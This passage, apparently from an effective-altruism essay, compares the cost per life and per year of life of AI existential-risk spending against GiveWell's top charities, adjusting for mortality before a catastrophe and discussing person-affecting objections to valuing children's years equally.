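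Most of the people saved are young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Life expectancy at birth is about 65 years in Africa and 55 in Nigeria, so a reasonable guess is that a child saved by one of these programmes will live around 60 more years. That makes the cost about $60 to $90 per year of life. The wait before a donation is used hardly affects this figure, because GiveWell commits the money in its main fund within six months.

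| | Published cost per life | Corrected cost per life | Corrected cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 comment, risk spread over 50 years | $125 | $160 | $5 |
| 2022 post, AI risk spread over a century | $375 | $780 | $25 |
| GiveWell's top charities | $3,500–5,500 | $3,500–5,500 | $60–90 |

In the first row, before the correction, the charities cost 28 to 44 times as much per life saved as AI safety. Excluding people who would have died before the catastrophe lowers that to 21 to 34 times. Counting years of life instead of lives lowers it further to between 12 and 20 times, because the people saved from AI would have about 35 years left on average, compared with 60 for the children the charities save.

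The second row loses more because its danger is spread over a longer period. Its advantage of 9 to 15 times shrinks to between 2 and 4 times. The post guessed how much the spending would achieve, and if it achieved only a fifth as much, the advantage would be gone. In the 2018 model, the charities were already cheaper, and the spending cost around 70 to 100 times as much per year of life. The model's write-up acknowledges this, but adds that the cost still compares well with what rich countries pay for health care.

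Mortality can also affect whether a very large budget is worth spending. A commenter on the 2022 post calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than the best charities if it cost less than $234 billion. If the risk were spread over the rest of the century, only about 60 percent of today's people would be alive on average when the catastrophe came, which lowers the limit to around $140 billion. The commenter thought the first percentage point might cost $10 billion and the next one more than $100 billion. The first is far below either limit, but the second is close to the lower one. GiveWell's current cost per life is higher than the roughly $3,000 implied by the commenter's calculation, and using it raises the corrected limit to between $170 billion and $270 billion.

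All of this assumes that a year of a toddler's life is worth as much as a year of an adult's. In response to the 2018 model, a philosopher objected that many people with person-affecting views don't accept this. They think death is worse for a twenty-year-old than for a two-year-old, who has no plans yet and little psychological connection to the adult they would become. On this view, saving small children from malaria is worth less than the table implies.

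It also reduces what anyone loses in the distant future, because people change as they age. The commenter guessed that this was like discounting future years by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, less than 30 percent of what today's people now stand to lose would still be at stake in thirty years, compared with 46 percent when every year counts the same. The commenter concluded that people who accept the account should care less about saving lives by either route and more about making existing lives better.
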